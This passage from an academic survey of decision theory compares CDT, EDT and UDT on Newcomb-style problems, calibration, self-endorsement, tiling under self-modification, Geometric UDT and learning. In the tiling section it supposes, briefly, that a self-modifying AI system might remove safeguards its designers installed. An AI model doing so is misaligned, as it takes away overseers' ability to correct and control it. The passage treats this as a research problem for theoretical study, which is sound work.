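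| What payoffs may depend on | Problem admitted at this stage | Theory meant to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Acts already performed | Ordinary choices | CDT |
| Responses to observations actually received | Newcomb's problem | Timeless decision theory |
| Responses to any possible observation | Counterfactual mugging | UDT |

A causal theorist can call the first class the fair one, and may add that averaging over procedures begs the question against CDT.

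### A decision problem as a function

In 2026 Demski proposed a definition that makes part of the fairness condition formal. He begins with a decision-point, which consists of a subjective state s and a set of available acts A. The subjective state contains the agent's probabilities and utilities, along with causal information if the theory needs it. A decision procedure p takes a decision-point and returns an act from A. A decision problem D is then a function, possibly a random one, that takes the whole procedure as its input:

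D(p) = (w, u)

Here w is a world (a record of what happened) and u is the resulting utility. The score of p on D is the average value of u. While working out the result, D may query p at several decision-points, including some that never arise in w, but it is not allowed to inspect the code that produces the answers.

The standard transparent Newcomb problem becomes a short sequence of steps.

1. D asks p what it would do on seeing the large box full.
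2. D turns the answer into a prediction, which is correct with probability 99%.
3. D fills the large box if the prediction is "take it alone", and otherwise leaves it empty.
4. D asks p what it does on seeing the box as it now is.
5. D returns the world and the payoff.

A problem of this kind cannot reward alphabetical reasoning itself, because two procedures that give the same answers to every query face the same chances of every outcome. But this does not rule out the Fiona case, since D could contain a copy of Fiona among its own steps and compare the copy's answer with p's without looking at p's code.

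In Demski's example of transparent Newcomb, the agent sees that the large box is *empty*, and he says that a UDT agent leaves the small box behind. One reader objected that the agent should obviously take both. The reader is right about the standard problem, in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. Demski's conclusion requires the predictor to consider what the agent would do on seeing it empty. She could also consider both cases and fill the large box only if she expects the agent to take it alone in each. The next table gives average payoffs under all three rules, assuming the predictor is right 99% of the time.

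| If full / if empty | Predictor asks about full | Predictor asks about empty | Predictor asks about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box alone / both | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Large box alone / large box alone | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| Both / both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both / large box alone | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |

Each rule has a different best policy. If the predictor fills the large box when it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing that box empty, the agent should leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty and take both boxes when it is full. This is the reverse of the best policy in the standard problem. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes under every rule.

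### The Smoking Lesion

Demski's definition also lets us check whether a problem can contain the agent it is supposed to test. The Smoking Lesion, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, has long been used as a counterexample to EDT. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

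Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, 20% of people smoke, and 80% of smokers have the lesion. Among 1,000 people, 160 of the 200 smokers and 40 of the 800 non-smokers then have the lesion. EDT uses the smokers' cancer risk for smoking and the non-smokers' cancer risk for not smoking. CDT uses the overall risk of 20.6% for both acts, because smoking does not affect cancer risk.

| | Share with the lesion | Cancer risk | Value by EDT | Value by CDT |
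|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoke** | 80% | 79.4% | $207,000 | $795,000 |
| **Refrain** | 5% | 5.9% | $941,000 | $794,000 |

EDT appears to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure in order to avoid bad news, whereas CDT recommends smoking.

If 1,000 CDT agents face this problem, they all smoke. Their choice has no effect on who has the lesion, so 200 of them have it, which is 20% of the smokers rather than the 80% given in the problem. Changing the number of smokers in the original statistics would not fix this, because if people with the lesion make up 20% of the population and 80% of the smokers, at most 25% of the population can smoke. The problem as described therefore cannot contain a type of agent that always smokes. A CDT agent that knows how it chooses must either reject the statistics or conclude that they describe other people.

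The statistics are also wrong for EDT agents who always refrain. Of 1,000 such agents, 20% have the lesion, not the 5% stated for non-smokers, so refraining is not the good news it seemed to be. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent when the agent's beliefs match what happens once it is in the problem. He considers it unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then criticise its answer, so by his standard the usual complaint against EDT fails.

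Greene instead repairs the problem by assuming that some independent process gives a fixed share of people the lesion, whatever their decision theory. With the figures above, smokers then average $795,000 and non-smokers $794,000, so any theory that recommends refraining costs its followers $1,000 on average.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists argue that EDT would recommend smoking anyway, because the lesion works by making people love smoking, and an agent can notice that feeling before it decides. Suppose that all 200 people with the lesion feel the urge to smoke, along with 50 of the other 800. Of these 250 people, 80% have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. An EDT agent that feels the urge faces the same 79.4% risk either way, so it smokes and gains $1,000. If exactly the people with the urge smoke, then 80% of smokers do have the lesion, but an agent that knows its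 own tastes learns nothing new from that statistic.

This is the tickle defence, where a "tickle" is any noticeable sign of the hidden cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended it to cases without a distinctive feeling. He argued that a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires. Someone who knows those beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, learns nothing more about the cause from the act. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, argued similarly about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation.

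In Newcomb's problem, however, an EDT agent that already knows its own inclinations would learn nothing about the opaque box from its choice, so it would take both boxes. On average, the defence gains EDT $1,000 in the Smoking Lesion but costs it $979,000 in Newcomb's problem.

Skyrms doubted that an evidential agent would reach the required state of self-knowledge. In his model, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better. An undecided agent at first favours one-boxing, so it becomes more confident that it will one-box. As it approaches certainty, the correlation between its act and the prediction weakens, and the advantage of one-boxing shrinks. The advantage disappears when one-boxing makes a full box only 0.1 percentage points more likely than two-boxing does. The agent then stops deliberating, nearly sure but not certain that it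 will take one box.

Simon Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent should keep deliberating, because the remaining correlation suggests that it still has something to learn about itself. In his model, the correlation continues to shrink whether or not the agent is close to a decision. Once the difference falls below 0.1 percentage points, two-boxing looks better, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

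This result assumes that the agent can eventually learn everything relevant about how it chooses. Huttegger accepts that a predictor might know more about this than the agent does. An agent that believes this thinks something besides its beliefs, values and decision rule affects its choice, so in his terms it does not act with integrity. He regards this as an uncomfortable position. But it helps an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that still sees a strong correlation takes one box and usually gets the million.

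Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem, Evidential Blackmail, to which they say Eells's defence does not apply. An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million on request. She sends the request, with a full explanation, if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the request reasons that paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one, so it pays.

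Self-knowledge doesn't remove this connection unless the agent doubts the researcher. Agents who would refuse receive the request only when there is a scandal, and their expected loss is $0.6 million. Agents who would pay receive it 99.6% of the time, and their expected loss is $100.2 million. Paying never prevents a scandal. This case is a stronger argument against EDT than the Smoking Lesion, because the agent's beliefs about the researcher and the scandal are true.

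### Lewis's objection to calibration

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, but he did not think decision theory should be limited to them. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he considers people whose choices respond to something besides their beliefs and desires, or who cannot quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. These people might well face a version of Newcomb's problem, and he thought it reasonable to ask what they should do. If he is right, we should not rule out a problem merely because a fully rational agent would know too much about itself to be in it.

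Demski replies that Lewis is thinking about how to advise somebody who already has these flaws, while someone designing an agent would not introduce them on purpose. Demski agrees that agents may be unable to inspect their own reasoning, but says they should still learn from experience how they behave. He also admits that real agents can be badly mistaken, and would give up calibration only in exchange for a more realistic account of learning. Huttegger adds that CDT is demanding too, since its users must weigh every relevant causal relationship. He thinks a comparison of the two theories should use the best version of each.

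Calibration doesn't exclude all the agents Lewis had in mind. Suppose that EDT agents decide to refrain, but that 8% of those with the lesion and 0.5% of those without it light a cigarette anyway. Only 2% of these agents smoke, and 80% of the smokers have the lesion, compared with about 19% of the non-smokers. An EDT agent with these accurate figures still decides to refrain, and it averages $980 less than a CDT agent who smokes. An evidential theorist could reply that the agent should consider what its *decision* indicates, not what its action indicates. But if the agent cannot tell the two apart, Lewis's objection still stands.

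### Two kinds of calibration

Demski regards Transparent Newcomb as well defined, although it seems to have the same defect as the Smoking Lesion. When the predictor considers what an agent would do on seeing an empty box, an agent willing to leave the $1,000 will hardly ever see one, so the situation in which we judge the agent almost never occurs. But D can determine what any procedure would do on seeing an empty box, and from that what the world will be like. In the Smoking Lesion, no similar method can make 80% of smokers have the lesion when everyone smokes.

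Demski distinguishes two conditions to capture this difference. Observation-calibration requires that when a query tells the agent it has made some observation, the agent's probabilities match the frequencies among the worlds from D where that observation is true. The predictor may still ask about an observation that the agent will not make. Subjective-state calibration requires the agent's probabilities to be accurate across all the occasions on which D presents them to the procedure, including those that the predictor only imagines.

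Suppose an agent that always takes both boxes faces the standard transparent problem 100 times. In each run, the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box. She makes one mistake, so the agent really sees a full box once. The agent is therefore told "the large box is full" 101 times, 100 times in the predictor's questions and once in a real sighting. The problem is observation-calibrated, because the box is full whenever the agent really sees it full, but it is not subjective-state calibrated.

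D meets the stricter condition only if the agent is told merely that it *appears* to see a full box and has an accurate probability that the predictor is imagining it. Even a CDT agent may then take one box. If the agent is imaginary, taking one box raises the chance that the real box is full from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. If the agent is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. If it cares about the real agent's money, it should therefore take one box whenever its probability of being imaginary exceeds about 0.1%. The accurate probability is about 50% for agents who always take one box and 99% for agents who always take both. Subjective-state calibration therefore favours updateful theories, because it gives the agent the information it needs to choose well after updating.

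This condition requires a rule for counting real and imaginary occasions, and there are competing rules in anthropics, the study of how observers should reason about which observer they are. Demski dislikes having to choose one to define a decision problem. The agent's probabilities may also have to change if the predictor imagines a scene and then ignores the answer, even though nothing else has changed. Observation-calibration avoids both problems.

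Under observation-calibration, CDT and EDT agents learn that the box is full, so they take both boxes and average $11,000. UDT does better because D responds only to the procedure's answers, which together make up its policy, and UDT selects the policy with the highest average payoff. Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for this advantage. An agent that chooses among policies can always choose the one an updateful agent would follow, so it never has to do worse on average. UDT needs a prior to compare policies, and D does not supply one.

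Demski prefers observation-calibration because it appears to be more general. A technique called superconditioning represents almost any change of belief as ordinary updating within a larger set of possibilities, so essentially every subjective-state-calibrated problem can count as observation-calibrated. Treating observation-calibrated problems as subjective-state-calibrated seems to require limits on what a predictor may ask. Demski is not certain of this, and says he could come to think that the two conditions cover the same problems, in which case generality would be no reason to prefer observation-calibration, the condition that favours UDT.

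## Judging a procedure by whether it endorses and agrees with itself

Comparing procedures by average payoff requires choosing a set of problems and their probabilities. Another approach is to apply a procedure to itself. An agent that uses the procedure may be able to make plans, restrict its future choices or switch to a different procedure. If the procedure serves the agent's goals well, it would be strange for the agent to want to avoid following it.

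People often run together four properties that such a test could measure.

- A procedure is dynamically consistent if an agent that uses it carries out its own plans.
- It has no need of commitment if the agent never gains from the power to bind its later choices.
- It is self-endorsing if the agent would keep it when free to choose a replacement.
- It tiles if the agent's later selves and successors would go on keeping it, as a tile repeats across a floor.

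### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Counterfactual mugging shows that a procedure can be dynamically consistent and still need commitment. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying $100 on heads is worth $450 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Suppose three agents hear about the offer before the toss.

A naive agent plans to pay because that plan looks best, but when the coin lands heads, it evaluates its options again and refuses. A sophisticated agent works backwards from its last choice. It foresees that it will refuse after heads, so it rules out the plan to pay and plans to refuse. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because it has adopted that plan.

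| | Plan before the toss | Act after heads | Average payoff | Most it would offer beforehand for a binding contract to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Pay | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| **Sophisticated** | Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $450 |
| **Resolute** | Pay | Pay | $450 | $0 |

The sophisticated agent does what it planned, so it is dynamically consistent, yet it would spend up to $450 on a contract that forced it to pay. The naive agent would benefit just as much from the contract but sees no need for one, because it expects to keep its plan.

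McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. It requires an actual resolution, so an agent that follows it and first hears of the offer after the coin lands heads refuses to pay, whereas a UDT agent pays in that case too.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can be resolute, since sticking to a plan may require an act that the agent no longer prefers. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys two kinds of argument that a rational agent can be. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Others argue that it is rational to act according to whichever way of deliberating is most beneficial.

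In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is willing to suppose that ideally rational agents can bind themselves, but he argues that a bound agent later carries out its plan like an automaton, without deciding anything. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it could not rationally decide to.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two abilities that can both be called binding. An agent might have extra options, each leading directly to the outcome of following some plan, or it might have extra willpower. Willpower doesn't help an agent that follows CDT or EDT, because it would carry out a plan that agrees with its theory at every step anyway, and carrying out any other plan would mean no longer following the theory. Resolute choice is therefore a rival to CDT and EDT rather than a skill their followers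 can add.

### Whether a need for commitment is a defect

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that the need for commitment does not count against a decision theory. In one of their examples, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

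Eve regards her choices as independent. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting the first adds 1/2 to her total and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she could stop after ten pieces and keep 1,023/1,024. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploitable in some situations, and that this is not a fault in the theory.

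Meacham gives the name "Binding Principle" to the general claim that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects it, partly because people once defended decision theories in a similar way, by saying that rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he finds that defence equally weak. Schwarz accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks ideally rational agents do need to be able to randomise.

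Satan's Apple is an awkward test of the principle because choosing a whole plan in advance doesn't fully solve it. Every finite number of pieces is worse than the next, so no finite number is best, and an agent that selects policies would also need a rule for settling on one that is good enough. Counterfactual mugging is a cleaner test because it has a best plan, which the sophisticated agent fails to follow.

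### The absent-minded driver

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that learns the coin landed heads knows something it did not know when it made its plan. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a case in which an agent seems to have reason to abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing unexpected.

A driver must pass one exit and take the next to get home. The exits look identical, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He can use chance to choose, but he has to use the same probability at both exits because he cannot tell them apart. If he continues with probability p, his average payoff is

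4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit. Of 300 drivers who follow this plan, all 300 reach the first exit and 200 reach the second. Since 300 of the 500 arrivals are at the first exit, he puts the chance that he is there at 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders the probability for both exits at once. If he is at the first exit, a new value of p brings him 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it brings him 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

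3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He therefore seems to have a reason to change. But drivers who continue with probability 1/3 average only 1, less than the 4/3 from the original plan.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only the choice in front of him. Let him continue at this exit with probability q, and let the probability at the other exit stay at 2/3. If he is at the first exit, continuing takes him to the second, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His expected payoff is then

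3/5 × 2q + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 8/5

The terms in q cancel, so he is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

This resolves the conflict for someone who treats the choice at the other exit as fixed. An evidential theorist may object that the driver will reason the same way at both exits, so any probability p he chooses will apply to both. His belief about where he is must then also change with p, because the first exit accounts for a share 1/(1 + p) of all arrivals. With that correction, the best p is about 0.53, which still departs from his plan, and drivers who use it average about 1.28. The discrepancy disappears if he gives each drive equal weight, however many exits it reaches, so whether he keeps to his plan depends on a disputed rule for counting occasions. UDT does not need such a rule here, because it evaluates the policy from the start of the journey, which gives p = 2/3.

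With different payoffs, a driver can agree with his plan at every step and still not have the best plan. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. The best plan is to continue at every exit. But a driver who always exits knows that any exit he reaches is the first, and that if he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0. He has no reason to change this one choice, so he keeps earning 1 instead of 2.

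### Using a decision theory to choose a decision theory

Skyrms discussed in 1982 whether a decision theory should recommend itself. CDT does not recommend itself if the agent expects to meet a suitable predictor. Suppose an agent learns today that Newcomb's predictor will examine it tomorrow, and it can adopt any procedure before then. By CDT's calculation, becoming a one-boxer causes a favourable prediction and pays far more on average than remaining a CDT agent. CDT therefore recommends switching to another procedure, but not to UDT, because switching today has no effect on predictors who examined the agent yesterday. The replacement CDT favours would still take both boxes when facing those predictors.

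Meacham says the Binding Principle affects the debate over self-recommendation, among others. An agent that could bind itself to taking one box would not need to give up CDT. Supporters of CDT could therefore use the principle to excuse the theory's failure to recommend itself, but they would need another excuse without it.

Schwarz doubts that becoming a one-boxer is generally wise for an agent that does not know what it will face. In his case of Newcomb's Revenge, the opaque box contains the million only if a demon expects the agent to take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. If predictions are 99% accurate, a one-boxer gets $979,000 more on average than a two-boxer in the original problem and $980,000 less in the revenge. The agent should commit to one-boxing in advance only if it thinks the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge. A commenter objects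 that people often reward trustworthiness, which resembles the original problem, and rarely punish it as the demon does. If so, the case for becoming a one-boxer depends on what the world is like.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, uses self-recommendation as a general test of decision theories. A theory is self-recommending if, when an agent uses it to choose a decision theory, it permits choosing itself. Otherwise it is self-undermining. Pettigrew claims that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If such a theory's verdicts were always right, using it would be impermissible, but he cannot see how it could be wrong to use a theory whose verdicts are always right.

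He also thinks the test improves on arguments that a theory leads to a sure loss in a particular series of choices. Such a theory might make up for the loss in other situations, and a decision theory is meant to weigh losses in some situations against gains in others. The test can involve a single decision, so it does not assume that an agent's earlier and later selves should agree, an assumption a time-slice theorist would reject.

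In Pettigrew's main setting, the agent knows it will choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states holds, but it doesn't know which such problem it will face. Expected utility theory endorses itself in this setting. It selects the option with the highest average payoff in each problem, so no other way of choosing can have a higher average across all of them.

Theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes can fail to agree with themselves. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory scores a two-outcome gamble by starting with the worse payoff and adding the possible improvement multiplied by a function of that improvement's probability. Suppose the function squares the probability, and an agent must choose between 0.3 for certain and a coin toss for 1 or 0. The toss scores 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so the agent takes the 0.3. Now suppose the agent chooses a strategy in advance, when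 it thinks it is equally likely to face this choice or one in which every option pays 1. Planning to take the 0.3 scores 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.7 = 0.475. Planning to toss the coin pays 1 with probability 3/4 and scores 0.75² = 0.5625. The theory therefore recommends the coin toss in advance but the 0.3 once the agent faces the choice.

Pettigrew's 2023 draft found that nearly all the rules he examined for agents with imprecise probabilities also undermine themselves. These agents use a range of probabilities, such as "between 20% and 40%", instead of a single number. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) revises this finding. It argues that the popular rules for imprecise probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require a strategy that agrees with expected utility theory across the possible decision problems. These rules also often forbid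 choosing at random among the options they leave open. The paper still finds that theories accommodating risk undermine themselves, but only under some kinds of uncertainty about which problem will arise.

These results assume that the states do not depend on the agent's choice, and the setting has no predictor who examines the agent's decision theory. Pettigrew's argument is weaker outside that setting. If a predictor penalises everyone who uses the correct theory, it can be wise to stop using it even though its verdicts are right. A causal theorist can give this answer in Newcomb's problem by using MacAskill's distinction between right acts and useful dispositions. A defender of risk-weighted theory would find it harder to give the same answer, because nobody in the coin-toss example responds to how the agent chooses.

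### What *Understanding Trust* proves

An agent that keeps its procedure today might still want to change the one its successor will use. This matters for AI safety because a self-modifying system might remove the safeguards its designers gave it. In early work, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) considered agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Such an agent would like to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem is an obstacle, because a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

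*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) develops this idea for agents that maximise expected utility. It divides an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other in any of a given set of ways. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties.

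In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. For each such act, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. So for any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification.

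Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which selects a whole policy at once. They assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy therefore does exactly as well as one that behaves the same way without self-modifying, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation and never has to trust itself at another time. They want to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

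UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it chooses one response at a time and may be unsure about the others. But it has the same weakness as the driver who always exits. In the stag hunt between two copies of the agent, a copy that expects the other to choose hare also chooses hare, even though it could gain by forcing the other to choose stag.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of its acts also looks at least as good when considered separately. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable.

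In the third theorem, the agent can reason about its later choice. Each modification can force only one response and cannot force a further modification. The proof compares a self-modifying act with ordinary acts.

1. Modifying the later self is worth as much as performing the harmless twin while the later self makes the same choice unforced. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and any act later.
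3. The agent expects to do at least that well if the later act is whichever one belongs to the best combination, even though it may not know which act that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "faith in joint argmax".
4. The agent is sure that its later self, maximising on its own, will choose that same act. It also knows that its later self uses UDT 1.0, so some ordinary act is at least as good as the modification.

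In this theorem, unlike the earlier ones, the agent trusts its later self because of what it knows about their shared procedure. The drawback is that step 3 assumes the agent already knows, or overestimates, how good the result will be, though it need not know what its later self will do. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which is hard to do without contradiction.

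The theorem shows only that the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself, so it might still do so when modifying itself and staying the same are tied. The theorem also uses a single prior to evaluate every moment. This suits an agent whose later selves share that prior, but the theorem does not establish when a person should trust a machine that started with different beliefs.

Learning creates further difficulties. Many learning agents occasionally explore by trying an act that does not currently look best. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that this breaks its own earlier tiling argument, because an exploratory act can be worse than the one that maximises expected utility. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's research plan, reports a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and refining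 them with more computation. Such an agent's early probabilities can be almost anything, so it would be reckless for the agent to carry out every commitment that looks good under them.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want instead with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias. The agent sees some practice tosses, then risks $10 for a chance of $100. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the chance of heads and pays if it is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the ones it saw and pays. They would like an agent with limited computing power to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but only conjecture which conditions would achieve this.

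### Conflict within one agent

Agents that disagree with their later selves may spend resources controlling those later selves. Demski's principle is that good advice should not set an agent's decisions against each other. It rests partly on a comparison with animals, whose teeth suit their food and whose hearts pump their blood.

He suggests one way to make this precise, using the agent's preferences at each point where it makes a decision. The agent is in conflict with itself if some other way of choosing would be better by its preferences at one point and no worse by its preferences at any other. By this test, the agent in the stag hunt with its copy is in conflict with itself if both choose hare, because in both rooms it would prefer that both had chosen stag.

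The test is more lenient about counterfactual mugging. If an agent refuses to pay after heads, the policy of paying would have been better by its preferences before the toss but $100 worse by its preferences afterwards, so neither policy is better at both points. If the agent instead buys a $10 contract before the toss to force itself to pay, it is in conflict and loses $10 as a result, because paying without the contract would have been $10 better by its preferences both before the toss and after heads.

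Demski does not think this is the only reasonable definition. An agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world might have good reason to refuse after heads. He wants a principle that allows this refusal without approving of pointless conflict.

### Geometric UDT

*Geometric UDT* offers such a principle by treating the choice of policy as a negotiation. It starts from a worry about machines that are supposed to learn what people value. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows, and the machine will soon discover which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table gives the average value of each policy under the designers' prior.

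| Policy | Values concern only the actual world | Values concern both possible worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | **100** |
| Make what people value | **95** | 95 |
| Make what people do not value | 0 | 95 |

When values concern only the actual world, UDT makes what people turn out to value. But people who love puppies might also care about what would have happened if people had loved rainbows. If they care about both possibilities equally, UDT makes rainbows whichever it learns people love, because rainbows are worth slightly more. The proposal calls such values "nosy neighbors".

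Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses and lets them bargain. If they reach no agreement, the agent follows the policy π₀ that an updateful agent would follow. Otherwise, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over π₀:

Π [EUₕ(π) − EUₕ(π₀)]

Here h runs over the hypotheses, and EUₕ is expected utility if h is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide the benefits of an agreement. It needs a rule that no gain may be negative, because two losses would multiply to a positive number, as a commenter points out. In the example, each world that the machine fills with rainbows is one it can't fill with puppies, so there is nothing to trade between the hypotheses, and the machine makes what people value.

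How updateless the agent becomes depends on how finely it divides its prior. In counterfactual mugging, if a single hypothesis covers both results of the coin toss, paying has an expected gain of $450 under that hypothesis, so the agent pays, as ordinary UDT does. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the heads hypothesis with no gain to offset it, so the agent refuses.

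Even then, it does not always act like an updateful agent. Suppose the same toss also decides a second mugging with heads and tails reversed. If the agent pays in both, it loses $100 and receives $1,000 whichever way the coin lands. It gains $900 under each hypothesis, so it pays in both, whereas an updateful agent refuses both and gets nothing.

The proposal has trouble with directly opposed hypotheses. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, no policy can help both. A policy that leaves these two unaffected might greatly benefit all the others, but the product of the gains is still zero because two of them are zero, so the agent is indifferent between that policy and π₀. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can help one without harming another. *Geometric UDT* suggests that the agent might then have to seek agreement among a smaller group of hypotheses that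 very probably includes human values.

One commenter thinks always making rainbows is the right answer when values concern both worlds equally, since it averages 100 under the designers' own prior and the alternative averages 95. *Geometric UDT* accepts this if an even mixture of puppies and rainbows is the best description of what people want. But if people have one true set of values and the designers are unsure what it is, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster. Both sides agree about the averages but disagree about whether an agent should maximise its average when that means ignoring one of the things people might value.

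That disagreement also affects whether Geometric UDT endorses itself. The policy it chooses maximises expected utility under some prior, but not necessarily the agent's actual prior. If the designers choose a procedure by expected utility under their actual prior, they will replace Geometric UDT with ordinary UDT and gain 5 in the example, but if they choose by bargaining, they will keep it.

### Bad procedures that endorse themselves

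Pettigrew does not claim that self-recommendation shows a theory to be good. A theory that permits every option also permits its own use. Maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case, permits its own use too. In his setting, the agent might face a problem in which every option has utility 0, the lowest possible. Every decision theory therefore has the same worst case, so maximin permits using any of them, including itself.

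Maximin can still waste money predictably. Suppose an agent can take 1 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. It is then offered a second choice, between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 only if it does not rain. Using maximin each time, it takes the certain payoffs and ends up with 2, although the two bets together would have paid 3 whatever the weather. If the agent knew in advance that it would face just these two choices, maximin would favour a strategy of taking both bets, so it would no longer recommend using maximin for each choice separately. A procedure can therefore be self-endorsing for one set of expected problems and not for another.

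Self-endorsement can also be accidental. Yudkowsky's agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will keep its procedure if the choice is between "keep" and "replace", but not if it is between "adopt another" and "keep". In *Desiderata for decision theory*, Benson-Tilsen regards stability under self-modification as crucial, because an analysis of an agent is of little use if the agent soon changes into something else. He adds that building a technically stable agent is probably not hard, and that the more interesting task is to find a natural or interpretable procedure that is also stable.

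UDT is stable whether or not its beliefs are accurate, because the first theorem in *Understanding Trust* holds for any prior. Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives every toss of a fair coin a 95% chance of landing heads, independently of the other tosses. In counterfactual mugging, it calculates that a policy of paying is worth 0.95 × (−$100) + 0.05 × $1,000 = −$45, so it refuses and forgoes an average of $450. However many tosses it sees, it still gives the next one a 95% chance of landing heads, and it has no wish to modify itself.

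## Judging a procedure by what it can learn

A UDT agent with a mistaken prior about coin tosses can endorse itself without ever correcting the mistake. Such an agent fails a standard defended by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who holds that a good procedure learns, so that its results approach the best available ones wherever experience makes that possible.

Kosoy explained her reasoning in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Philosophers and LessWrong writers usually give the agent a finished model of the world, such as a causal graph, and ask how it should choose. Kosoy objects that realistic agents have to learn everything they know. She argues that a type of model is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that type, so nobody can assess a theory of choice separately from a theory of how the agent gets its beliefs. Demski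 agreed with this point in his reply.

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and uses reinforcement learning, trying different acts and gradually favouring those that have brought the most reward. One-boxing has brought it $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so it learns to one-box. Kosoy finds this striking because such a learner looks like a CDT agent. The learner treats the regularities it has found as causes, so it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

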